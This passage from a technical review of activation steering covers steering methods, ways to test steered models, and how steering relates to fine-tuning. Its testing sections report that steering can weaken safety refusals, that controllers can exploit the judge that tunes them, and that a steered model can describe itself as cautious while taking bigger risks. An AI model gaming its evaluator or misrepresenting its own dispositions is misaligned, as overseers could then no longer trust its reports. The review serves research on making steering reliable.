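The difference was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge. Averaged over the twelve settings, AISP's response won on 43% of prompts and Best-of-N's on 38%, with the rest drawn. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, provides better evidence because its unit tests check answers independently of the reward model. AISP solved 41.4% of the problems and Best-of-N solved 34.1%.

Kanai and colleagues also measured how far AISP's text distribution moved from the original model's. When they raised λ from 0.1 to 1, the KL divergence fell from 141 to 19, while the average reward barely changed (from −2.15 to −2.12). Most of the deviation at the lower setting therefore did not improve the reward.

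They also reran RE-Control, and it scored far below both methods. On HH-RLHF with Gemma3-4B and the Eurus reward model, its diversity score fell to 0.00003, a clear case of oversteering. On SHP, its edits seem to have been too weak, with a KL divergence of only 0.17. But they tuned only the learning rate of RE-Control's value function, not the size or number of the updates to the edit. RE-Control also generates a single response, whereas AISP picks the best of 1,024. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the value of feedback at every token.

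### MISVO: a penalty on the change in the output

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, keep the idea of one vector per position but replace the length penalty with the Fisher matrix. Their method, MISVO, starts with all vectors at zero. In each round the steered model samples K responses, and the method updates every vector u(t) at once:

u(t) ← u(t) + η·(g(t) − λ·F(t)·u(t))

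Here η is the step size and g(t) estimates the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest. For each response, MISVO takes the direction that makes the token at position t more likely. It multiplies this direction by the response's reward minus the average reward of the other responses, and averages the results over all K responses. The update therefore makes tokens from above-average responses more likely and tokens from below-average ones less likely.

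In the earlier three-token example, with the logits as the state and K = 2, suppose one response uses the second token and scores 4, and the other uses the first token and scores 1. The reward differences are 3 and −3, and g is (−1.5, 1.5, 0). With a step size of 0.1, the first logit falls by 0.15 and the second rises by 0.15, which raises the second token's probability from 0.09 to about 0.12. The update uses only the scores, so the reward can come from any source, including unit tests.

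The term F(t)·u(t) pulls the vector back, more strongly in directions that change the token probabilities more. MISVO estimates F(t) from the first round of responses, which come from the unedited model, and reuses the estimate in all later rounds. This requires no extra responses and no gradients through the transformer's layers.

### What the bounds cover

An edit at one position changes the probabilities for the token there and, through that token, the text that follows. The exact gradient of the KL divergence over whole responses has a term for each effect. MISVO's penalty leaves out the term for later text. It also computes F from the original model's probabilities and texts, although the steered model gradually moves away from them.

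Entesari and colleagues prove that, for a fixed response length, the resulting error is at most a constant times the squared length of all the edits together. Halving the length of every edit halves the penalty's gradient but cuts the maximum error to a quarter. For small enough edits, the penalty's gradient therefore points in nearly the same direction as that of the exact KL divergence.

The theorem does not guarantee accuracy for large edits or limit how errors build up over many rounds. Its constants are also large. One of them includes the square root of the vocabulary size, about 316 for 100,000 tokens, and the bound adds up edits from all other positions. At the edit lengths used in the experiments, the bound allows errors far larger than the gradient itself. The theorem also does not cover text quality, so experiments are needed to test whether the penalty helps in practice.

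### What "best so far" measures

Entesari and colleagues tested MISVO with four open models on 500 SHP prompts, and with three of those models on 120 problems from the programming benchmark MBPP+. A small reward model scored the SHP responses, and the MBPP+ score is the share of unit tests a program passes. All three methods in the table generated the same number of responses per prompt, 256 for the two smaller models and 1,024 for the two larger ones. For AISP on MBPP+, the table gives the result from the better of two settings.

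| Task and model | Best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, LFM2.5 (1.2B) | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| SHP, Gemma3 (4B) | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| SHP, Llama-3 (8B) | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| SHP, Phi-4 (14B) | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| MBPP+, LFM2.5 | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| MBPP+, Gemma3 | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| MBPP+, Llama-3 | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |

MISVO has the highest mean in six of the seven settings, counting its tie with Best-of-N in the last row. Its leads on MBPP+ are modest, given that its results on the two smaller models varied by two or three points between runs. Its diversity and coherence scores were close to those of Best-of-N, though neither measure detects false statements.

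Each figure is the average, across prompts, of the best score found during the whole search. The best score tends to rise with the number of attempts, even if the responses are no better on average. Suppose a model's responses to a prompt have normally distributed scores with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The best of 16 responses will score about 8.5 on average and the best of 256 about 10.6, with no change to the model. Comparing the best steered response with a single unsteered one would wrongly attribute this gain to steering.

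MISVO is fairly compared with Best-of-N at the same number of responses. With a budget of 256 responses, Best-of-N draws all of them from the original model, while MISVO draws 16 from it and 240 from steered versions. The differences between the two columns are therefore the benefit of steering: 0.4 to 1.0 points on SHP and 0 to 3.6 percentage points on MBPP+. MISVO took about twice as long as Best-of-N in the two models timed, even with the same number of responses.

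For MBPP+, the same unit tests guide the search, select the program and determine the score. The 73.9% pass rate is therefore the share of problems solved with access to the tests and 256 attempts per problem, not the chance that a single answer works. On SHP, the same reward model guides the search and scores the responses, and no independent judge compared them, so some of the gain may come from exploiting the reward model.

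The average score within each round is a better guide to whether the steered model itself improves. For LFM2.5 on SHP, this average rose from round to round with MISVO but fell in later rounds with AISP. Entesari and colleagues consider the fall consistent with oversteering.

They also compared several penalties on 100 SHP prompts with the same model. The lengths and KL divergences in the table are for the vectors after the last round.

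| Method | Best reward | Length of all edits | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO (Fisher penalty) | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Best-of-N | 8.89 | – | – |
| Penalty on KL itself | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Penalty on squared length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |

As in the three-token example, an edit's length does not determine its effect. AISP's edits are more than five times as long as those made without a penalty, but their KL divergence is less than twice as high. This is probably because AISP copies the random vectors of its best responses, including the many components that contributed nothing to the score. MISVO's edits are 28% shorter than those made without a penalty, and their KL divergence is 71% lower.

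This is good evidence that the Fisher penalty keeps the model closer to the original without losing reward, but weaker evidence that it works better than a length penalty. The length penalty was so strong that it almost prevented steering, and Entesari and colleagues did not report a weaker version with a KL divergence near MISVO's. The reward differences are also uncertain. With a KL divergence of 0.9, the length-penalised model is nearly the original, so it should score about the same as Best-of-N, but it scored half a point lower. Either the procedures differ in some other way or 100 prompts are too few to measure such small differences reliably.

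Oddly, penalising the KL divergence directly also led to both a lower reward and a higher KL divergence than penalising an approximation of it. The exact gradient requires estimating the effect on later text from a few samples, which can be very noisy, but the experiment does not establish that this is the cause. A final KL divergence of 47.5 is not small. The user may receive a response from an earlier round with smaller edits, but nobody measured how far the selected responses are from the original model's.

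### Edits in earlier layers

AISP and MISVO edit the state just before the logits, where W alone determines the effect on the next token. For an edit in an earlier layer, the Fisher matrix has to account for all the layers between the edit and the logits. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) describes how to carry the matrix back through the network, so that it measures a change in a hidden state by the resulting change in output.

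*FishBack* (2026) uses this to correct a steering direction. If a probe gives the direction q, plain addition moves the hidden state along q, while *FishBack* moves it along M⁻¹q, where M is the matrix for that layer. Suppose q = (1, 1) and M is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, so a change in the first entry of the hidden state adds nine times as much approximate KL divergence as an equal change in the second. The plain edit (0.5, 0.5) and the corrected edit (0.1, 0.9) both raise the probe's score by 1. The corrected edit is longer, but its approximate KL divergence is 0.45, compared with 1.25 for the plain edit.

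Next-token probabilities don't capture everything that an edit in an earlier layer can change, such as which parts of the prompt the model uses.

### SKOP: protecting attention

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, limit this side effect. They correct a fixed vector once, before use, rather than optimising an edit for each prompt. The vector, r, is a difference of means, and they add it to the queries in the attention layers. Each layer has several heads that compute attention separately, and each head has its own r.

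A token's attention score is the product of the query and the token's key. Adding r to the query with a strength of 1 changes token j's score by r·k_j, leaving out a scaling factor. As with logits, adding the same amount to every token's score has no effect. Attention moves from token a to token b only if r·(k_a − k_b) is negative.

In tests on mathematics, reasoning and instruction following, Luo and colleagues found that in contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of a head's attention. They call these the focus tokens and the rest the tail. Steering often moved attention from the focus tokens to the tail, and more so at higher strengths. In one example, a model steered towards power-seeking wrote that a mathematics problem did not give the cost of a pizza, although the prompt included it.

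An obvious remedy is to remove every part of r that changes the relative scores. But r acts only through those scores, so removing all of it would also remove the steering. Even a partial version, which removed directions with 20% of the variation among keys, eliminated most of the effect. Their method, SKOP, removes only the directions that separate focus tokens from tail tokens:

1. For each head, it collects the key differences k_a − k_b between focus tokens a and tail tokens b on a few hundred or more ordinary tasks.
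2. It finds the few directions that account for 90% of the squared length of these differences.
3. It removes those directions from r, but only in the 20% of heads where r would disturb the balance most.

For example, suppose two focus tokens have the keys (4, 1) and (4, −1), a tail token has the key (0, 0), and r is (−1, 1). The first entry accounts for 94% of the squared length of the key differences, so SKOP changes r to (0, 1).

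| Attention weights | Focus token 1 | Focus token 2 | Tail token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| With r = (−1, 1) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| With r = (0, 1) | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The corrected vector still changes attention a great deal, but mostly between the two focus tokens. Luo and colleagues suspect that these shifts account for most of the remaining steering effect, though they haven't tested this directly.

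The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model scored power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) from 1 to 4. TruthfulQA tests whether answers are true and informative, and ARC contains science questions.

| Test | Unsteered | Same vector, uncorrected | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Corrigibility | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
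| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| ARC | 66.3% | 34.2% | 65.0% |
| GSM8K | 75.2% | 22.5% | 66.6% |

SKOP kept at least 94% of the uncorrected vector's gain on the three steering tests and avoided most of the damage on the other two. It also preserved these abilities better than a LoRA model did in the same experiment. Another attention-based method steered more strongly, reaching 81.6 on TruthfulQA, but it solved only 10% of the GSM8K problems.

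The difference is exaggerated because Luo and colleagues picked the strength with the greatest steering effect for each method, regardless of the damage to general quality. Anyone who also checked general quality would have used the uncorrected vector at a lower strength. SKOP still preserved more ability across the whole range of strengths they tried, so its advantage is probably real, but smaller than in the table.

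The correction matters more in long contexts, where the model has to find a few relevant tokens among thousands. In texts of 16,000 tokens, the unsteered model retrieved a hidden fact 97.8% of the time. Steering it with a vector that makes it put its answers in quotation marks reduced this to 72.6%, or to 88.2% with SKOP. The model also used the right format more often with SKOP (71.6% against 36.4%). These results come from one model and one formatting instruction.

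SKOP works because editing the queries affects attention through a single term. The more common edit, adding a vector to the hidden state between layers, changes the queries, keys, values and MLP input at once. Luo and colleagues leave that case to future work.

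## Testing a steered model for failures

Most of the results so far are averages over prompts that resemble the training data, and the scorer that guided the controller often also graded the text. These averages don't show whether steering made the answers to some prompts worse or changed something that nobody measured. A fuller test has five steps. At each step, the unsteered model answers the same prompts, and only the difference between the two models' answers counts as an effect of steering.

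| Step | Failure it catches | How the failure shows in the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure the effect on each prompt | Steering backfires on some prompts | The mean rises, but some individual changes are negative |
| 2. Try unfamiliar prompts and longer conversations | The effect fades, or the text degenerates | Scores fall on new prompts or from turn to turn |
| 3. Test unrelated skills and behaviours | Side effects | Other scores change by more than a random vector of the same length would change them |
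| 4. Repeat the model's safety tests | Weaker safeguards, or needless refusals | The model answers more harmful requests or refuses more harmless ones |
| 5. Score the text with a judge that played no part in tuning | The controller exploits its own judge | The gain shrinks or disappears |

### One prompt at a time

Suppose that each prompt has a good and a bad answer. Let m be the logit of the good answer minus the logit of the bad one, so the model prefers the good answer when m is above zero. A vector of strength 1 has these effects on ten prompts:

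| Prompts | m before | m after | Likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | 1 | bad → good |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | good → good |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1 | good → bad |
| Mean of all ten | 0.05 | 1.0 | 60% good → 70% good |

Steering improves both summary figures but makes three of the six originally correct answers wrong. Tuning the steering strength to raise the mean makes these errors worse. If the effects are proportional to the strength, doubling it raises the mean to 1.95 but lowers those three prompts to −2.5.

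Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found this pattern in real models. They made difference-of-means vectors for 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy, and applied them to Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they measured m at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results. They call the line's slope steerability. In the example above, the slopes are 2, 2 and −1.5. On several datasets, nearly half the questions had a negative slope.

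The answer labels explain part of this. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training data so that the wanted answer was labelled A as often as B, but some vectors still worked much better when it was B, and others when it was A. Splitting the per-prompt results by an irrelevant feature such as the label requires no new experiments and can reveal that a vector encodes something other than the intended behaviour.

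*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* later confirmed the finding by comparing vectors made from different types of training prompt. On average, every type moved samples in the intended direction, but 29% to 43% of samples moved the wrong way, and on the six least steerable datasets about half did. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that vectors from seven prompt types point in different directions but perform about equally well, so rewording the training prompts is unlikely to help. He concludes that a single direction is too simple to describe many behaviours.

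These percentages count every negative slope, including those that may be too small to change the answer. The datasets also come largely from the collection that Tan and colleagues used, so the later studies repeat their result more than they extend it. But the problem persists in newer models, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) still describes steering as "not uniformly reliable".

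Anyone who scores sampled text instead of logits needs several responses per prompt, both with and without steering. With only one of each, a vector that does nothing would appear, by chance, to worsen the responses to about half of the prompts.

### Unfamiliar prompts and later turns

Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on unfamiliar prompts by making them without an added instruction, then applying them to prompts with an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steering mostly still worked well on the datasets where it had worked well before, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the effect was weaker on average. Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the instruction. This is a problem because people usually steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

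A vector can also pick up the topic of its training examples. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) caused this failure on purpose by drawing about 90% of the examples for ten concepts from one topic. A vector made from plain averages then pointed mostly towards the topic (its cosine similarity with the topic direction was 0.85, where 1 means the same direction), and its score fell by 46%. Their method, CCS, keeps the parts of the vector along which examples of the wanted concept vary more than examples of other concepts do, and its score fell by only 12%. A test on topics absent from the training data would reveal the faulty vector. A new dataset is not enough if its prompts are similar to the training prompts, which limits what we can conclude from Kong and colleagues' test on HarmfulQA.

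Conversations add a further difficulty, because the model reads its own steered replies and the edited keys and values stay in memory. Xenos and colleagues tuned several methods on the first turn and then continued for 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, on five concepts. They counted the replies that were both fluent and on the concept:

- Difference-of-means steering fell from 36% to 10%, as the model got caught in repetition loops.
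- A system prompt asking for the concept fell from 91% to 71%.
- CCS fell from 93% to 80%.

With CCS, the share of replies on the concept rose from 95% to 98%, so the loss was in fluency. A strength that suits the first turn may therefore be too high for the fifteenth. The test covered five concepts in one model, and the best result came from the method that Xenos and colleagues invented, but the collapse of the standard vector is too large to be explained by tuning.

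Steering can also fade over a conversation. The steered model in *DIAL* (2026) scored 0.65 lower over turns 2 to 10 than on the same requests asked alone, even though steering the hidden state at every token should keep the effect from weakening as a prompt instruction's does. By turn 10 it scored 0.75, compared with 0.16 for an unsteered model. A version trained with earlier turns placed before half of its requests stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. Asking each later request on its own is a useful control because a falling score could otherwise mean only that the later requests were harder.

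An average quality score may miss repetition, so repetition needs its own measure. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measures the share of sentences that closely match the meaning of a sentence from an earlier turn, and the share of four-token sequences that already appeared in an earlier turn. Both shares naturally rise as a conversation gets longer, so they are evidence of a failure only when they exceed the unsteered model's.

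### Unrelated skills and behaviours

*SteeringSafety* measures side effects across 18 datasets, grouped into nine areas such as bias, hallucination, reasoning and social behaviour. Let y be the unsteered score on a dataset and y′ the steered one, both between 0 and 1. The benchmark uses two formulas:

Effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y) over the target datasets

Entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)² over all other datasets)

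Raising a target score from 0.6 to 0.7 closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, so the effectiveness is 25%. Squaring the side effects keeps gains and losses from cancelling. If one unrelated score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 10 points. The formula also counts improvements as side effects, so the individual scores are needed to tell improvements from harm.

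Five steering methods, tested on three models of 2 to 8 billion weights, changed reasoning scores by less than 2 points in this measure. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring a brand, were the most vulnerable, with declines of up to 76%. A researcher who checked only reasoning would have concluded that steering had almost no side effects. The small change in reasoning scores also depends on a safeguard in the benchmark, which discards any setting that changes the next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions too much (an average KL divergence above 0.1). Without such a limit, Luo and colleagues' uncorrected vector removed most of a model's ability in school mathematics.

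The same kind of steering can have opposite side effects in different models. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right, so an average over models would hide both shifts. In Qwen-2.5-7B, reducing one kind of bias sometimes made another kind worse. Conditional steering, which adds the vector only to prompts that meet a condition, reduced most side effects but didn't remove them. It did poorly on bias because the bias questions were too similar to ordinary instructions for the condition to separate them.

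Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects on a larger scale in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They defined 67 behaviours, from conciseness to admitting uncertainty, and made a difference-of-means vector for each in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were made for. They applied each of these vectors at five strengths to 96 prompts, and a judge model scored every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. A vector's side effect on another behaviour is the slope of that behaviour's score against the steering strength.

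Of all the pairs tested, 33% to 50% showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 per vector. The median size was a modest 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of strengths, but random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007. About 64% of the variation followed one pattern, in which the model explained more and took more initiative, or became terser. Response length accounted for at most 19% of the side effects, so it does not fully explain this pattern.

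The angle between two vectors can't predict side effects in general, because it is the same whichever vector is used to steer, while the effects often run one way. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best variant explained 23%.

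Ong and colleagues predict the direction of a side effect with

predicted effect on behaviour j = r_j · (P·v)

where v is the steering vector, r_j is a linear probe for behaviour j in a later layer, and P is a matrix that estimates how a change in the steered layer appears in that later layer. They fit P and the probes on unsteered text only. Among the strongest predicted effects, the sign was right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the commoner sign. This is accurate enough to decide which behaviours to test first, though not to skip the tests.

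### Existing safeguards

Several studies that Ong and colleagues cite found that steering towards a harmless goal can weaken a model's existing safeguards. Developers therefore have to rerun the safety tests the original model passed at every strength the controller may use. Each test needs harmful requests as well as harmless ones that sound dangerous, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Ong and colleagues also found no positive correlation between a steering vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal, so their results don't support the common shortcut of assuming that a vector with low similarity is safe.

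The number of prompts matters because failures may be rare. If a steered model gives no harmful answers to n independent prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 100 prompts, that is about one harmful answer in 33. The result also applies only to the kinds of request tested, and an attacker will look for others.

### A judge that was not used for tuning

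A controller tuned against one judge may learn that judge's preferences. A gain that disappears under another judge is a sign of this. Pref-CTRL's largest improvement over RE-Control nearly disappeared when another judge scored the same text.

Ideally the second judge is a person. Xenos and colleagues asked 23 people to rate 296 responses on the same scale as their judge model. The people ranked all five methods in the same order as the model, although the model gave lower fluency scores. The model's rankings were therefore more trustworthy than its absolute scores.

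In the side-effect study, a second judge model from a different family agreed closely with the first (rank correlation 0.93), but blind human ratings reproduced the first judge's ordering on only four of fifteen headline behaviours. Two language models can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that a person would see the same change. Many of the side effects were small, so people may have had trouble noticing them. The map of 67 behaviours is still a good reason to test for side effects, but its individual entries need human confirmation before anyone relies on them.

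### Questionnaires and behaviour

A new judge doesn't help if it is given the wrong text to evaluate. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, October 2026) showed that it can be misleading to test whether a model has been steered towards a trait by checking whether its answers to a personality questionnaire change.

One study compared nine ways of making a steering vector for risk-taking in four open models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Two tasks measured behaviour. In one, the model decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other, it decides how far to pump up a balloon. Going further in either task can earn more but risks a loss. Two questionnaires collected the model's self-reports, one about personality in general and one about willingness to take risks. The same vector was applied at the same strength in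 the tasks and the questionnaires.

Each vector's score was the difference between its effects at strengths 1 and −1, divided by the standard deviation of the same difference for random vectors. A test passed only if the score was above 3.5. The table gives the share of tests that passed and the median effect.

| Source of the vector | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person, or of a broad personality type | 0 of 40; 0.7 and 0.4 | 31 of 40; 6.6 and 8.9 |
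| The model's own choices in a task | 16 of 16; 42.1 | weak and inconsistent; 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a task | 11 of 16; 6.2 | 24 of 32; 6.9 on the personality questionnaire, 33.4 on the risk one |

Steering vectors derived from descriptions made the models describe themselves as risk-takers without making them take more risks, even at higher strengths. Vectors derived from the models' own choices made them take more risks without changing how they described themselves. Only vectors derived from task instructions affected both, and much of their effect was superficial. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions linked to surface features, such as a preference for large numbers, the instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on behaviour and the choice vectors kept 74%.

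The vectors that changed a model's behaviour were nearly at right angles to those that changed its self-report. Kocielnik and colleagues could therefore add one of each, and when they reversed the sign of the self-report vector, the model's self-report and behaviour moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. This means a steered model can, for example, describe itself as more cautious while taking bigger risks.

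The study covers one trait and measures single decisions by the probabilities of the answers, so it doesn't show how an agent would behave over a long task. Even so, one clear case is enough to rule out questionnaires as validation for steering that is meant to change behavior, which has to be tested by measuring behavior. Testing on one task is not enough either, since the choice vectors kept only 7% of their effect when the model switched from one task to the other. They had changed how the model played a particular game more than its general tendency to take risks.

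### What feedback could correct

Some of these failures come from using one fixed strength for every prompt, and a controller that measures the result could adjust the strength. But its adjustment rule has to match the direction in which the model responds. For example, a controller for the ten prompts might have a target of m = 2. After each attempt, it would add 0.25·(2 − m) to the strength and run the same prompt again. The table compares a prompt that started at m = −1, which the vector helps, with one that started at m = 0.5, which the vector harms.

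| Attempt | Helped prompt: strength | Helped prompt: m | Harmed prompt: strength | Harmed prompt: m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.38 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 0.89 | −0.84 |
| 3 | 1.31 | 1.63 | 1.60 | −1.90 |

The controller approaches its target on the first prompt, but on the second, every correction increases the error and leads to a larger correction. The controller needs to estimate the slope for each prompt, for example by trying a small edit first. It would then calculate that a strength of −1 takes the second prompt to exactly 2. RE-Control does something similar by using a gradient to recompute the best direction at every state, which works if its value function is accurate.

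Feedback could also help correct drift over a conversation. A controller could lower the steering strength when repetition rises and raise it when the concept fades, which no fixed schedule can do for every conversation.

Side effects are harder to control, because feedback can correct only those that someone measures, and a controller that sets only a vector's strength has one number to adjust. If the vector makes answers more polite and less accurate, no strength will add politeness without reducing accuracy, so the designer has to add another vector or accept a compromise.

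Feedback can't correct an error in the measurement itself. Suppose a probe always rates a model's caution 3 points too high. A controller with a setpoint of 10 will bring the reading to 10 and the true value to 7, and its records will show no error. The same happens if the controller relies on a faulty reward model or on the model's self-reported appetite for risk. Measuring more often doesn't help, because every reading contains the same error. Someone has to compare the readings with a different kind of evidence, such as the number of cards the model turns over.

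## Comparing results with fine-tuning

Part of the comparison between steering and fine-tuning needs no experiment, because some edits to hidden states are weight changes under another name.

### Edits that are weight changes

The last step of an MLP multiplies its internal values m by a matrix W_d, and the layer adds the result to the incoming state x. Steering with a fixed vector after that layer gives

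x + W_d·m + α·d

This is the formula for an MLP with a bias term, a constant that a layer adds to its output. A developer could save α·d in the model file as a bias, and the steered Llama-7B would then be an ordinary model with 4,096 extra parameters. This works only if α·d is the same at every token. If a controller steers the reply but not the prompt, or changes α during generation, a bias can't reproduce the steering.

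Suppose instead that the size of the edit depends linearly on the activation. If a matrix W produces the output y = W·z, and the edit adds a vector v in proportion to w·y, then

y + v·(w·y) = (W + v·wᵀW)·z

The added matrix is a column times a row, so it is a rank-one weight change, the lowest rank LoRA can use. Projecting out a direction d is the case where v = −d and w = d. For the earlier direction, d = (0.6, 0.8), this multiplies the state by a matrix with rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), which turns (3, −1) into (2.4, −1.8), as before. Applying the same matrix to everything that writes into the hidden state (the token vectors and the outputs of attention and the MLPs) makes the projection permanent.

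LoRA can also approximate a fixed steering vector α·d. It has no bias term for adding a constant, but hidden states tend to have large, almost constant values along a few directions. If w is one of these directions and w·h is about 50 at every token, the rank-one update vwᵀ with v = α·d/50 adds roughly α·d each time.

This equivalence does not hold for RE-Control, which computes its edit by taking many gradient steps through a value network. The edit is therefore neither a constant nor a linear function of the hidden state, and no fixed change to the model's existing matrices reproduces it exactly.

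### Where the equivalence ends

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, extend the algebra to a whole MLP. In most current models it computes

MLP(h) = W_d·m, with m = φ(W_g·h) ⊙ (W_u·h)

where φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If fine-tuning changes all three matrices slightly, the output changes by approximately

(ΔW_d)·m + W_d·Δm

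An edit to h before the MLP also changes m, so it can produce something like the second term. It can't produce the first term, because W_d doesn't change. An edit after the MLP can produce the first term because it can add anything to the output. Adila and colleagues conclude from this that steering after the MLP can account for updates that steering before it cannot.

Even the second term matches only in form, because fine-tuning can change W_g·h and W_u·h separately, whereas a single edit to h changes both.

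They then compare two positions after the MLP. An edit can read and change the MLP's output alone, or it can wait until the layer has added that output to the incoming state and edit the sum. For a fixed vector the two are identical, because the order of addition doesn't matter. For an edit that depends on the state they differ, since the sum also carries what attention and earlier layers have written. In a small Llama model, the MLP's output had only 40% to 70% of the magnitude of the sum, so Adila and colleagues edit the sum, in every layer. (That ratio describes the states themselves. It doesn't measure how much of a fine-tuning update an edit to the MLP's output would miss.)

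Their theoretical target is the difference between the fine-tuned model's hidden state and the original's:

δ = h_fine-tuned − h_original

Adding δ reproduces the fine-tuned model by definition. But δ differs for every token, and computing it requires the fine-tuned model. Steering can replace fine-tuning only to the extent that some simple function of h approximates δ.

Each approach can also make changes that the other cannot. For example, suppose a layer's state is a single number x and its output is x + F(x), where F(x) is x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Fine-tuning the MLP's output weight multiplies only F(x) by γ, while a linear edit after the layer multiplies the whole sum by β.

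| Change | Formula | Output for x = −1 | Output for x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x + F(x) | −1 | 4 |
| Fine-tuning | x + γ·F(x) | −1 | 2 + 2γ |
| Steering | β·(x + F(x)) | −β | 4β |
| Both | β·(x + γ·F(x)) | −β | β·(2 + 2γ) |

Suppose a task requires an output of −2 for the first input and 2 for the second. Fine-tuning alone fails because it cannot change the first output, and steering alone fails because its second output is always −4 times its first. Using both works, with β = 2 and γ = −0.5. In a real model, x and F(x) have thousands of entries and usually point in different directions, so an edit can partly separate them, although Adila and colleagues expect this to require large matrices. Real fine-tuning can also change F.

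The whole account is first-order, so it ignores products of small changes. Adila and colleagues warn that it may fail when the changes are large. A steering vector at full strength can be half as long as the hidden state it edits, and the algebra for the MLP is of little use for changes that large.

### A weight edit that broke a loop

One experiment shows how much a small change of this kind can do. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, repair the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with about 800 million parameters. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, the small model tended to repeat itself endlessly on mathematics problems, and it reached the 32,768-token limit in 85 of the first 96 test answers.

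Astra had at most 50 rounds in which it could read and change the weights through Python and run the model on practice problems, but it used no gradient descent. It traced the loops to a direction that the MLPs of layers 15 and 19 kept adding to the hidden state. To weaken that direction, it changed 131,072 weights in those layers, 0.016% of the total.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
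| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics answers cut off at the limit | 93% | 33.1% |

If such a repair changes only W_d, steering can reproduce it exactly by adding (ΔW_d)·m to the MLP's output while the model runs. Suppose an MLP outputs (2, 5) and the second entry causes the repetition. Halving the second row of W_d changes the output to (2, 2.5), and so does a controller that subtracts half of the output's component along (0, 1). Both produce the same text, so the result is evidence about small edits in general, and the choice between editing weights and editing hidden states is a matter of convenience.

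The model's gains in mathematics, including a sixfold gain on MATH-500, could come entirely from finishing more of its answers. The share of answers that reached an end rose by about 60 percentage points, more than the score on either mathematics test. A control experiment with Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck in loops, supports this explanation. Astra's edits raised that model's MATH-500 score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. The researchers conclude that such edits can remove obstacles to abilities a model already has, but won't necessarily create new abilities.

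Outsiders may find it hard to repeat the diagnosis on a stronger model. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not involved, says in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* that Astra could probably do this only because its training had included similar earlier experiments by people. According to the article, the repaired models are also thousands of times smaller than Astra. The sixfold figure compares the repaired model with a broken one, but a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning would be more useful for choosing a method.

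### Trained edits against SFT and LoRA

Most steering vectors in this field come from averages of hidden states. A different family trains the edit by gradient descent, on the same examples and with the same loss as fine-tuning. The best known is ReFT (representation fine-tuning, 2024), which changes the state only along r chosen directions, the rows of a matrix R:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(W·h + b − R·h)

R·h is the state's current position along those directions, and W·h + b is the target position learned in training. The edit removes the difference completely, so ReFT is a proportional controller with a learned setpoint that depends on the state. Kong and colleagues cite ReFT's results as evidence that editing hidden states can outperform fine-tuning.

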